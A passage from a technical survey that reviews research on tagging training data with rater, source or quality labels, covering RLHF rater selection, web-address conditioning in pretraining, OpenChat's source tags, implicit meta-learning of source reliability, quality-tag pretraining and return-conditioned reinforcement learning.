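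When each question went to a random rater, the controller earned an average final reward of 396 for balancing and 259 for walking. Sending each question to the most reliable rater raised these to 756 and 890. The balancing results varied widely across the five runs, with standard deviations above 330, so the walking result is the stronger evidence.

The algorithm was given every rater's true reliability, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge would not be feasible with real people. On some questions, all four raters were unreliable, so choosing the best one could not help much there. The researchers tried to avoid such questions by asking raters to compare similar clips. This helped slightly with walking but hurt balancing unless they also favored questions on which their reward models disagreed.

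Liu and colleagues describe later methods that choose the question and the rater together, including one in which rater reliability varies with the type of prompt. Setting a tag is a different kind of choice, made after the labels have been collected, about which rater's answer to predict rather than which rater to ask next.

### Taste and error

The survey by Liu and colleagues includes an example from PRISM where a disagreement would have a right answer. A user asks who the South African president is. One reply names Jacob Zuma, and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa, who succeeded Zuma in 2018. A rater who prefers the first reply because they think it is correct has made an error, and would probably change their mind after checking. Two raters who disagree about whether a reply is too blunt may have nothing to check, since they differ in taste, in a broad sense that includes moral and political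 values.

Choosing a better rater makes sense when raters disagree because some of them make mistakes. Daniels-Koch and Freedman's simulated raters all share one true reward, so one of them is the most reliable on each question. If raters differ in taste instead, choosing one means choosing whose values to train the policy on.

Gordon and colleagues argue that developers already choose whose judgments count when they use a majority vote, which favors the largest group, and that they should make this choice openly. Their standard classifier's predictions differed from Black raters' judgments by 1.12 points on average and from Asian raters' by 0.83. Modeling raters individually reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62. If a developer dismisses a minority's consistent judgments as noise, the policy will learn to ignore them.

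But treating all disagreement as a matter of taste leaves mistakes uncorrected. A reward model that accurately represents someone who thinks Zuma is still president of South Africa will reward the policy for agreeing with that person. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a user could fill a jury with racists, and that a platform could use juries to avoid blame for its decisions. They recommend that organizations publish the composition of their juries.

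Many judgments involve both. Gordon and colleagues give a reason based on expertise when they suggest that LGBTQ+ people may be better informed about transphobic comments. When explaining how they allocated seats, seven of the moderators mentioned a group's relevant experience or knowledge, and six mentioned its marginalization or past harms.

It is often impossible to tell from the labels alone which explanation is right. Asking the same person twice reveals random slips, as it did with the eye doctors, but it doesn't distinguish a consistent mistake from a consistent taste. Raj estimates that differences between PRISM raters' slopes far exceed the rating noise and attributes them to values, but a rater who is always impressed by confident falsehoods would also have a stable slope. Separating mistakes from tastes requires outside evidence, which researchers can get by checking the facts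 or by showing them to the rater and asking again.

### Raters with few or no labels

In Raj's method, a rater with no labels gets the population's average slope and offset. The blended lines did worse than the shared line at around three ratings per person and better at five or more, while separate lines needed 20 ratings per person to match it. Raj therefore recommends the shared line until a person has given five ratings. Blending made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. It also pulls the lines of people with few ratings closest to the average, which can erase real differences if underrepresented groups supplied fewer ratings.

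A reward model that stores a vector for each user has none for a new user. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) points out that PAL, which learns separate weights for each user, works only for users seen in training. The paper's version of PAL replaces the stored weights with a network that predicts them from a profile containing the user's five most recent posts.

Raj's formula would treat an ideal rater who never judged anything as average. A developer could write the judgments an ideal rater would have given and put them in the prompt, but Wang and colleagues' swapping test suggests that a reward model might make little use of them.

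### Training a policy for a chosen rater

Some researchers also give the policy information about raters. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a policy that receives a vector inferred from a few of the user's choices and learns to adjust its behavior to that vector. Such a policy serves the user's preferences whether or not the user judges well.

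Raj relabeled preference pairs using the corrected rewards, then trained new policies on those pairs. Accuracy on pairs from people outside the training data rose by 8.81 percentage points for a Llama model and 12.90 for a Mistral model. In another test, the uncorrected reward collapsed once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, but the corrected reward did not. Both experiments adjusted for how people use the rating scale and did not select an expert.

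Daniels-Koch and Freedman's controllers come closer to serving an expert, but the experts supplied the labels. None of these experiments trained a policy against a reward model set to an ideal rater, which would be a harder test than predicting held-out judgments. Liu and colleagues warn that training moves a policy toward replies that were rare or absent in the original comparisons, and toward those the reward model scores too highly. If an expert judged only a small share of the comparisons, the reward model's prediction of that expert's verdict on an unusual reply would depend heavily on patterns learned from other raters.

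## Language models trained with the source of each text

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word of a text, so its labelers are the people who wrote the text. A web page's address could serve as a source tag, but developers usually discard it. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy in language models, points out that a model trained without these tags can distinguish its sources mainly by superficial features of their style.

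### Adding web addresses to pretraining

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-phase method called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, each document begins with the domain name of the site it came from, such as en.wikipedia.org. The model's input includes the domain name, but the training loss counts only the words of the document. For the last 10%, the documents have no domain name.

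The final phase prepares the student for prompts without an address. The researchers tested their students on ten sets of questions, with five worked examples in each prompt. When the prompts had no address, a student trained with addresses throughout averaged 50.3%, and an ordinary student averaged 55.7%. Spreading the untagged 10% evenly through training raised the average to 56.4%, and saving it for the end, as MeCo does, raised it to 56.7%. MeCo reached that average with 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while an ordinary student needed 240 billion. These students had 1.6 billion parameters. With 3 or 8 billion parameters, MeCo's advantage over an ordinary student was 0.6 points. Each result comes from a single training run.

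The gain in pretraining doesn't depend on what the addresses mean. When the researchers replaced each address with a random string, so pages from the same site still shared a tag, the average was again 56.7%. It was 56.6% when they replaced the addresses with short machine-written topics, such as "technology leader biography". Gao and colleagues suggest that the student may learn which groups of documents are most useful, or may organize what it learns by group.

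In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) later tried to reproduce the gain with a different dataset and different testing software. MeCo's schedule gave no improvement, and the tagged and ordinary models both averaged 46.7%. But when they mixed in untagged documents throughout training and used full page addresses, the tagged model averaged 47.8%. After 60 billion tokens, it matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion.

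Full addresses also reveal what a page is about. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond URLs* that the end of an address often summarizes the page. This makes the text easier to predict, so some of the benefit may come from knowing the subject rather than the source.

Developers of large models have started to use source tags. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model whose pretraining texts each begin with a line giving the content type, language, domain and source.

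### Setting the address at test time

MeCo's student still responds to web addresses after the final training phase, which leaves them out. With no address or worked examples in the prompt, it got 54.7% right on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Adding the address of a trivia site, www.factmonster.com, before the question raised the score to 60.9%. Adding boards.4chan.org, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. Most of the 7.3-point gap between the two scores comes from the trivia site's gain. On three other tests, the gap was between 4.0 and 4.6 points. Five worked examples with no address gave 63.8% on CommonsenseQA, a larger gain than either address gave.

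Gao and colleagues also invented a web address for each of their ten tests, without trying alternatives. They used www.factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, and www.socialskillsassessment.com for a test about social situations. With five worked examples in each prompt, the invented addresses raised MeCo's average from 56.7% to 57.2% and the ordinary student's from 55.7% to 55.8%.

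The paper's introduction attributes a six-point gain on CommonsenseQA to the invented address factquizmaster.com, but the detailed results show that gain for factmonster.com, a real site. On OpenBookQA, factquizmaster.com raised the score only from 51.2% to 51.6%. The invented address tested on CommonsenseQA was www.quizsmart.com, which added 1.4 points for MeCo's student and 1.3 for the ordinary one. The evidence that invented addresses help is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it matters which of two real addresses is used.

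An address that never appeared in training can still help, because the student processes each address as a series of word pieces. The training data contained "fact" and "quiz" in the addresses of other sites, along with the pages that followed, so the student can predict what a site with such a name would contain. The random strings worked just as well during pretraining, but a newly invented one would not help, because it would have no familiar parts to generalize from. Describing an evaluator who was absent from training relies on the same ability to combine familiar words.

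A quiz site's address may raise the student's score because the site's pages resemble the tests in subject and format, with short factual questions followed by answers. A higher score therefore doesn't show that the student treats the address as a sign of accuracy. The trivia site and 4chan differ in format and subject as well as in reliability. Comparing two quiz sites, one of them full of wrong answers, would separate the effect of reliability from that of format and subject.

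Models trained without source tags also learn something about web addresses, because web text often mentions sites by name. Setting the address to en.wikipedia.org made the ordinary model's writing less toxic too, although the effect on MeCo's model was larger. To find out how much the tags add, researchers need to give both models the same information at test time, but the CommonsenseQA comparison of the trivia site and 4chan covered only MeCo's model.

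Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, made this comparison for news articles. They trained some students with each article's address, country and continent, and others with the text alone. They then asked 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and gave every student the country and continent. Each question came with two countries, and the researchers counted how often a student's preference shifted toward the right answer for both. Training with tags helped, but the untagged students reached most of the tagged students' scores. With 1 billion parameters, the tagged student succeeded on 7.78% of questions and the untagged student on 6.04%. With 3 billion, the tagged student succeeded on 24.13% and the untagged student on 21.36%.

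### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as labelers

Source tags can also be useful in fine-tuning, where a developer may have only two sources and know which is better. In *OpenChat*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the open language model Llama 2 13B on about 70,000 chatbot conversations that users had shared online. GPT-4 wrote the replies in about 6,000 of them, and the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the rest. The researchers tagged each conversation by adding "GPT4" or "GPT3" before the speakers' names, and they always used "GPT4" at test time.

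The researchers derived their training method from reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a reward. Every GPT-4 reply gets a reward of 1, and every GPT-3.5 reply gets a smaller reward. Write p(y | x, s) for how often source s gives reply y to prompt x in the data, and q(y | x, s) for the student's probability of that reply. The student should maximize

average reward − β · KL(q ‖ p),

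where KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from those in the data, and β sets the size of this penalty. The best possible student is

q(y | x, s) ∝ p(y | x, s) · exp(r(s) / β),

where r(s) is the reward for source s. Training can approach this student without any reinforcement learning, by maximizing the sum of

w(s) · log q(y | x, s), with w(s) = exp(r(s) / β),

over all the conversations. This is ordinary fine-tuning with a source tag and a weight on each example. Wang and colleagues simply set the weight to 1 for GPT-4 and 0.1 for GPT-3.5.

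The reward depends only on the source, so under any one tag it multiplies every reply's probability by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The best possible student under the GPT-4 tag therefore imitates the GPT-4 replies in the data, whatever the weights are. The weights matter in practice because a real student has limited capacity and uses the same parameters for both tags. At a weight of 0.1, the roughly 64,000 GPT-3.5 conversations count about as much in total as the 6,000 from GPT-4.

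The table shows the effect of removing the tags or the weights. The scores are average win rates on three chatbot benchmarks, in which an AI judge compares the student's replies with those of an older OpenAI model or GPT-3.5.

| Conversations | Source tags | Weights | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | yes | yes | 77.3% |
| All | yes | no | 74.0% |
| All | no | yes | 60.5% |
| All | no | no | 52.7% |
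| GPT-4 only | no | no | 64.5% |
| GPT-3.5 only | no | no | 42.8% |

Removing the tags lowered the score by 16.8 points, about five times as much as removing the weights. Adding the GPT-3.5 conversations to the GPT-4 conversations raised the win rate by at least 9.5 points with tags, but made the student worse without them, even when the GPT-3.5 conversations had a tenth of the weight. With tags, the student could learn how to hold a conversation in general from GPT-3.5's examples, while also learning which features of the replies were specific to GPT-3.5. Scores fell substantially when the researchers set the tag to GPT-3.5 at test time.

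The student did better than GPT-3.5, which produced most of its data and averaged 62.0% on the same benchmarks, but worse than GPT-4, the labeler named in the tag, which averaged 89.3%. GPT-4 was the usual judge and might favor replies that resemble its own, so Wang and colleagues also used two other judges to try to rule out this bias. They acknowledge that giving all of a source's replies the same reward may be too simple, since some of GPT-3.5's replies are better than some of GPT-4's.

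### Learning which source is reliable

The OpenChat researchers decided which source was better. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a student model could infer from the data which source was better and then learn more from that source.

They fine-tuned Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced the names in the questions with meaningless aliases, so a question might be "What did xyz do?" and its answer "Queen". Separate training examples, called definitions, linked the aliases to names. Each definition began with one of two random six-character tags, here called R and U.

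In the first stage of training, the student saw definitions and questions with answers. Definitions tagged R were true, meaning that if one linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answers about xyz were right for Cleopatra. Definitions tagged U were false, so if one linked abc to Socrates, the answers about abc were wrong for Socrates. Definitions and questions were always in separate examples, so the student had to connect them using information stored in its parameters.

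In the second stage, the student saw only definitions, for new aliases and new people. A third of the definitions had the R tag, a third the U tag, and a third a new random tag. The researchers asked questions about the new aliases without a tag in the prompt, and counted an answer as right if it fitted the person in the definition. The student did better on aliases defined with the R tag than on those defined with the U tag. The difference was small but statistically reliable over 20 repetitions, each with new random strings. It was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias.

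The strings had no meaning before training, so the student could only have learned the difference from how well each tag's definitions matched the answers in the first stage. Favoring R in the second stage could not have reduced the training loss, because that stage had no questions. The student learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, but it used the content of R's definitions more when answering questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, meaning that the first stage changed how the student learned in the second, although nobody had designed the training to do this. They found the same effect in other language models and in an image-recognition network. Among the Pythia models, it first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters.

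One possible explanation is that training on a new R definition changes the parameters in a way that also improves answers to questions about that person. After the first stage, the updates from a definition and from questions about the same person pointed in more similar directions for R definitions than for U definitions. The effect also weakened with larger batches (more examples per update), as expected under this explanation, but the student's performance fell generally, so the evidence is not conclusive.

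The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were. When definitions with either tag were true half the time, the tag made no difference. When R definitions were true 95% of the time and U definitions were false 95% of the time, the student absorbed the false R definitions more than the true U ones, even though the answers in its training data contradicted those false R definitions. A student can thus absorb more of a source's mistakes when that source is usually right.

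When the researchers asked for the name behind an alias, the student did better on definitions with the new tag from the second stage than on those with R. They could not explain this. When they combined the two stages into one, the student did better on definitions with R.

The tag in this experiment affects what the student learns, and nobody sets one at test time. This suggests a different use for tags, in which a developer first teaches the student which sources are reliable using facts that someone has checked, then continues training on tagged text that nobody has checked. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that if conspiracy theories or common misconceptions are frequent enough in the training data to support one another, the student could learn to treat their sources as reliable. All of these experiments used artificial data, and the researchers say the effect still needs testing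 on the data that real language models learn from.

### When the prompt is too short to reveal the source

A student trained with tags often has to work without them. If nobody sets the tag, it has to average over the possible sources, as an untagged student averages over its labelers:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, j) · p(j | x), summed over all sources j.

The first factor is what source j would write next, and the second is how likely it is that j wrote the text so far. Tagged training makes the first factor easier to learn, because the tag identifies the source. But it gives the student less practice at the second, because the student doesn't have to infer the source.

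Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) isolated this trade-off in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*. Their texts are strings of symbols generated by artificial grammars. Each grammar applies five sets of rules in turn, and each set comes in two versions, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. Depending on the experiment, the tag reveals the version used for the first set, the first three sets or all five. Half of the training texts had a tag, and half had blanks in its place. At test time, the researchers gave the model the beginning of an untagged string and checked whether it completed the string grammatically.

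| Rule choices in the tag | 5 symbols in prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Given only five symbols, the students trained with detailed tags almost always failed, while the untagged student succeeded about 80% of the time. With 25 or 50 symbols, the students whose tags revealed one or three choices did slightly better than the untagged student. The most detailed tags gave no clear advantage at any length.

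To check the explanation, the researchers trained simple classifiers to identify the grammar from each student's internal activity. After five symbols, the classifiers did no better than chance on the students trained with three or five choices in the tag, but did better on the untagged student. Most of this difference disappeared after 50 symbols.

The size of the effect depends on both factors in the formula. Suppose a question comes from an encyclopedia but could also have come from a forum, where the right answer has a probability of only 0.3. From a short prompt, an untagged student infers a probability of 0.8 that the source is the encyclopedia, and under that source it gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. Its overall probability for the right answer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. A tagged student has learned the encyclopedia better and gives the right answer a probability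 of 0.95 there, but it cannot infer the source from this prompt and assigns each source a probability of 0.5. Its overall probability is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.63. If a longer prompt lets both students identify the encyclopedia with probability 0.95, the tagged student gives the right answer a higher overall probability, 0.92 compared with 0.87 for the untagged student.

A developer could easily overlook the damage, because the researchers found almost the same average loss for all four students when they predicted the next symbol without a tag, both at the start of a string and later on. The students had untagged texts in half of their training and still did badly on short prompts, so including some untagged text doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

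*URLs Help, Topics Guide* reports a milder version of this pattern in experiments on real web text. With five worked examples in the prompt, the student trained on addresses scored 1.1 points higher than the ordinary student. With shorter prompts that contained no examples, it scored only 0.2 points higher.

Setting the tag avoids the problem, because the student no longer has to infer the source. In the grammar experiment, students given the tag at test time predicted the next symbol much better than students without it. On web text, choosing an address to suit each test raised the average score of Fan and colleagues' student from 47.8% to 48.3%. But whoever sets the tag has to choose well, as the 4chan result shows.

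When the student has to infer the source, the writer of a prompt can also influence that inference. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student trained on Wikipedia and Reddit, where a few sentences in the style of Reddit could be enough to make the student continue as a Reddit user would. Supplying the source as an input removes the inference, p(j | x), from the prediction. The paper's model, MANCELLE-3B, receives its tags through a separate channel that the text cannot alter. It kept to its settings under adversarial prompts that overcame prompt-based control of similar-sized models. Its tags describe the content of the coming text instead of naming a source, so the result is more direct evidence for the separate channel than for source tags.

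## Quality scores in place of source names

OpenChat gave all of a model's replies the same source tag, whether they were good or bad. A quality tag instead gives each text its own score, and the operator asks for a high score at test time. This works without knowing who wrote the text, but it requires a scorer, which can be a person, a trained model or a simple program.

Write q for the score. By Bayes' rule, a student with enough data and capacity learns

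p(y | x, q) = p(y | x) · p(q | x, y) / p(q | x).

The factor p(y | x) is the untagged student's prediction, which averages over everyone who wrote the data. The factor p(q | x, y) is the probability that the scorer gives answer y the score q. Asking for a high score therefore shifts the average prediction toward answers that the scorer tends to rate highly. Suppose a tenth of the writers give a certain answer, and the scorer marks that answer "good" 90% of the time and every other answer "good" 10% of the time. The "good" tag raises the answer's probability from 10% to 0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%. An answer that no writer gave still has a probability of zero.

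### A good or bad tag on every sentence

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used quality tags to keep unwanted content out of a language model's writing. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, for three separate goals: avoiding offensive text, scored by a trained classifier; avoiding personal information such as email addresses, detected using pattern rules and a name recognizer; and following Python's style guide, scored by a standard style checker.

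The researchers split each document into sentences or lines. They put a "good" marker before each segment whose score reached a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. For personal information and code style, a segment counted as good only if the scorer found nothing wrong. At test time, the researchers began the text with the "good" marker and blocked the student from producing the "bad" one.

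The researchers compared tagging with four other ways of using the same scores. Filtering drops low-scoring documents and repeats the rest. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the words in bad segments, and two methods from reinforcement learning give high-scoring text more weight. The classifier's average toxicity score for the student's writing was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with tags. The researchers also measured general ability by how closely each student's predictions matched those of a much larger model. On all three tasks, no other method beat tagging on both measures.

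Filtering was the strongest alternative. It produced fewer style violations than tagging, and it was the only method to match ordinary training on a programming test when the student had 100 attempts at each problem. But on two of the three tasks it moved the student furthest from the larger model's predictions.

Using the tags from the start worked better than adding them later. For personal information, the student trained with tags throughout scored 0.0013, while one that received tags only in the second half of its training scored 0.0018. When another language model wrote prompts to draw out unwanted text, the tagged student resisted much better than the ordinary one on offensiveness and personal information, but its scores were still getting worse after ten rounds.

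The same scorers tagged the training examples and graded the results. An offensive sentence that the classifier missed would have been tagged "good" in training and counted as inoffensive in the test. The experiment shows that a student can learn to write sentences its scorer rates well, but the results don't show where the scorer is wrong.

### Grades and critiques from a judge model

Three years later, *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used quality tags to make a model more capable. The researchers, most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, had the open language model Qwen3-30B-A3B rate each training document from 1 to 5 for writing style, expertise, educational value, factual content and efficiency, then give an overall grade and a critique of one or two sentences. They trained some models with the grade before each document, in words from "low" to "high", and others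 with the critique.

A 7.5-billion-parameter student trained from scratch with grades averaged 48.7 on eight tests, compared with 43.1 for an ordinary student. Only the math and code documents in two of the training collections had grades, and these made up about 22% of the training text. The largest gains were in math, where the score on the GSM8K grade-school word problems rose from 35.8 to 50.2. Grades helped less in supervised fine-tuning, adding 0.8 to 1.7 points on three datasets. Cui and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the careful selection of fine-tuning data, which makes the examples differ less in quality.

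The researchers also continued training a model already trained on 95 billion tokens, again with grades on the math and code documents. The table shows how the model's scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and HumanEval, a programming test, depended on the tag at test time.

| Tag at test time | Average of eight tests | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.3 |
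| Low | 46.6 | 21.2 | 36.3 | 38.4 |
| Medium-low | 50.4 | 32.4 | 43.5 | 46.5 |
| Medium | 52.2 | 39.9 | 49.7 | 46.8 |
| Medium-high | 53.1 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 |
| High | 51.7 | 43.9 | 46.6 | 42.8 |
| Ordinary student | 46.8 | 29.7 | 39.6 | 37.2 |

Without a tag, the student's average score was exactly the same as an ordinary student's, so all of the average gain came from setting the tag. MeCo's student, by contrast, finished its training on untagged text and kept its gain without a web address.

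Cui and colleagues report their method's score using "medium-high", the tag with the best average, but they picked that tag by its performance on the same tests that produced the score. Simply asking for "high" would have gained 4.9 points instead of 6.3. The ordinary student had the same choice of prefixes, which makes the comparison fairer, but it had never learned what the grades meant, so it had less to gain from the search.

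In separate experiments on math and code, the researchers picked the best tag for each test. This mattered little for MATH but a great deal for the programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP.

| Test | Ordinary student | Tag set to high | Best tag for this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.9 | 49.4 | 52.1 (medium) |
| MATH | 38.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 (medium-high) |
| HumanEval | 35.6 | 36.0 | 44.8 (medium-low) |
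| MBPP | 49.6 | 50.3 | 60.6 (medium-low) |

The researchers searched more widely for a critique to use in the prompt. They had an AI coding agent collect representative critiques from the training data, added short phrases such as "High quality content", and tried all 50 candidates on the benchmarks. The best one gave an average of 55.7. But the ordinary student also rose to 49.6 with a critique in its prompt, so praise at the start of a prompt helps somewhat even without tagged training. To run such a search for a new task, an operator would need questions with known answers.

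The programming results suggest what went wrong with "high". The judge's rubric gives higher grades to polished, educational writing and has no category for whether a program works. Only about 3.5% of the code documents earned the top grade, and Cui and colleagues found that these tended to be templated examples. When asked for "high", the student wrote longer programs and more often used libraries that the test environment lacked. On MBPP, missing libraries caused 11.7% of its programs to fail, compared with 4.1% under "medium-low".

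For the student from the first table, "high" lowered the score on the original version of MBPP from 49.6 to 21.8, mainly because the student gave its functions more descriptive names than the test used. The researchers then rewrote the test to supply the name, and the student scored 52.1 with no tag, 59.4 with "high" and 61.5 with "low". If "low" works at least as well as "high", the gain on this test can't come from asking for quality. One possible reason for the gain is that only math and code documents had grades, so any grade also indicated that the document was math or code.

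Cui and colleagues trained students on math documents with only the top grade, the top two grades or the top three, and including the lower grades improved results. The student limited to the top grade eventually got worse during training, probably because it had too few documents and kept repeating them. All of these students had tags, so the experiment compares keeping weak text with discarding it. Korbak and colleagues instead compared tagging with filtering.

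### Asking for a score above the data

In both of these studies, the highest tag was one the student had seen in training. With a numerical score, the operator can ask for more than any example achieved. Researchers have tested this most directly with agents, programs that choose actions in a game or simulation and earn rewards for them. The return is the total reward over one episode, and a trajectory is the record of that episode's states, actions and rewards. In return-conditioned learning, the student learns to predict each recorded action from the state and the return that followed, a quality tag that the environment supplies.

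*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) describes the two best-known versions, both from 2021. Decision Transformer takes as input the recent states and actions, along with the total reward still to come at each step. The operator sets the initial target for that total, and the system subtracts each reward as the agent earns it. If the operator sets a target of 90 points and the first action earns 10, the next target is 80. RvS uses a simpler network whose only inputs are the current state and the target average reward per remaining step, so a target of 80 points with 40 steps left becomes 2 points per step.

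Ideally, an agent asked for twice the return would earn it. Nguyen and colleagues tested RvS and Decision Transformer on recordings of a simulated two-legged walker, requesting higher returns than the best recording had earned. RvS's performance held steady on two datasets of fairly good walking. On a third, where most recordings had low returns, it dropped quickly once the requested return passed a point near the dataset's maximum. Decision Transformer's performance held steady on all three.

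That steadiness seems to come from the model ignoring the requested return. Decision Transformer receives the state and the requested return as separate inputs, and its attention layers can ignore one of them. When Nguyen and colleagues merged the two into a single input, which the network could not ignore, performance tracked the requested return within the range of the data and fell quickly beyond it.

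Nguyen and colleagues give high-return trajectories more weight in training. For RvS, they also raise the recorded returns of the best trajectories by random amounts while keeping the actions the same, so the student learns to answer a request for an impossibly high return with the best behavior in its training data. These changes improved RvS by 18% and Decision Transformer by 8% on a set of simulated walking and running tasks. They aimed to make performance level off instead of collapsing as the requested return rises. They consider it hard, and perhaps impossible, to make performance keep rising with the request when the data are poor.

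### Good steps that never occur in one trajectory

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of why asking for a higher return can fail. An agent starts at A or B and can reach a middle point, M, from either. In the recordings that start at A, the agent takes each of two first moves half of the time. One of those moves leads to M, where the agent always makes the wrong second move, and every recording from A earns 0. In the recordings that start at B, the agent goes through M, makes the right move there and earns 1.

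The best plan from A is to go to M and make the right move. The data contain each half of this plan, but no single recording contains both. If the operator asks for a return of 1 at A, no recording shows what to do, because none from A earned 1. If the operator asks for 0, the agent heads for M half of the time, but the requested return is still 0 when it arrives, so it makes the wrong move. Dynamic programming, the more traditional approach, avoids this problem. It learns from B's recordings that M is worth 1, and then that moving from A to M is also worth 1. Researchers call this joining of partial paths "stitching".

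A neural network might still generalize to the missing request, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated point that had to move around a wall to a goal. In an easy version, all the recordings from the starting area headed toward places from which other recordings reached the goal. RvS did almost as well as dynamic programming, but Decision Transformer failed because it reads the whole history, and every recording with that history had gone on past the goal. When the researchers added recordings that set off from the start in an unhelpful direction, RvS failed too. It had succeeded earlier by copying the most common behavior, and the high request had not helped.

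More data would not necessarily solve the problem. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves that it can persist even when actions have no random effects and the data include every action in every state. For any method that uses only the current state and the return, there is a case in which the agent falls short of the best possible return by at least half a point, in an environment where the reward is at most one point per step. A list of states, actions and returns doesn't reveal the reward for each step, so two environments with different rewards can produce identical training data. Zhou and colleagues also prove that Decision Transformers with longer histories can fail. To solve this, they learn a simulator of the environment from the data, use it to generate new trajectories that may join the good parts of existing ones, and train the return-conditioned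 student on those.

*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changes the requested return instead. In its example, three recordings earn 75, 80 and 81, and a combination of their moves would earn more than any of them. The standard procedure can't earn more than 81, because subtracting each reward from the request keeps the agent on the returns of a single recording. Liu and colleagues drop the subtraction and, at every state, request the highest return that any recording earned from there onward. They prove that the result is never worse than with the standard procedure.

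In the example with points A and B, this method would set the requested score to 0 at A and 1 at M, and the agent would succeed half the time instead of never. A version that looks several steps ahead can find the best plan the data support. In both versions, the requested score at each state stays within what some recording achieved from that state.

The same difficulty could affect multi-step written answers, where one labeler begins well and another finishes well. A single score for the whole answer doesn't show which part was good. Korbak and colleagues found that tagging each sentence or line worked substantially better than tagging each document as a whole. This fits the explanation, although they were not testing it.

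### Scores that reward luck

A high return can also come from luck. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a safe action always earns a little less than 1, say 0.9, while a gamble has a 10% chance of earning 1 and otherwise earns nothing. Each action appears equally often in the recordings. Every recording with a return of 1 comes from the gamble, so an agent asked for 1 always gambles and earns 0.1 on average. Asking for 0.9 would fix this case.

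Sometimes no requested return will make the agent always choose the best action. Suppose the only possible returns are 0 and 1, one action succeeds 90% of the time, and the other succeeds 10% of the time. If the recordings choose the better action only a tenth of the time, then by the calculation at the start of this section, an agent asked for 1 chooses each action half of the time. The success rate rises from 18% in the recordings to 50%, but always choosing the better action would give 90%. Asking for 0 would give a lower success rate than asking for 1.

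Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a general limit. With unlimited data, the gap between the return requested and the average return achieved is at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H²,

where ε is the probability that a step has an unexpected outcome, α is the smallest probability, over the possible starting points, of the requested return appearing in the data, and H is the number of steps. If nothing is random and the best possible return appears in the data from every starting point, asking for it gives the best possible behavior. But a return can have a positive probability and still be extremely rare. The researchers construct a case with no randomness in which learning to make the right first move takes on the order of 10^(H/2) recordings, or ten billion for an episode of 20 steps.

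Return conditioning does well when the recordings are already good. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that Decision Transformer beat both dynamic-programming methods they tested when the data were 25 human demonstrations of handling a pen with a simulated hand. Dynamic programming did better on most of their other datasets, especially mazes where the recorded behavior was very random.

### What imitating success achieves

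Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, works out what a student gains by imitating only the attempts that succeeded. He proves that this is a cautious form of improvement: it makes the largest gain available, to a first approximation, without moving too far from the recorded behavior. The data themselves set the limit on how far it can move. In every state,

relative improvement = amount of change in behavior = variance of the actions' success rates / (average success rate)².

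Here, relative improvement is the expected gain from changing the choice in that one state, divided by that state's success rate. The chi-squared divergence, a standard statistical distance, measures the change in behavior. In the case above, the average success rate is 0.18 and the variance is 0.0576, so the ratio is 1.78. The success rate should therefore rise by 178%, from 18% to 50%.

The improvement can be tiny. In Russo's example, two options appear equally often in the recordings, and they succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitating the successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, only 1% of the gain from always choosing the better option. Russo proves that exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate, so when the method fails, it leaves the behavior almost unchanged.

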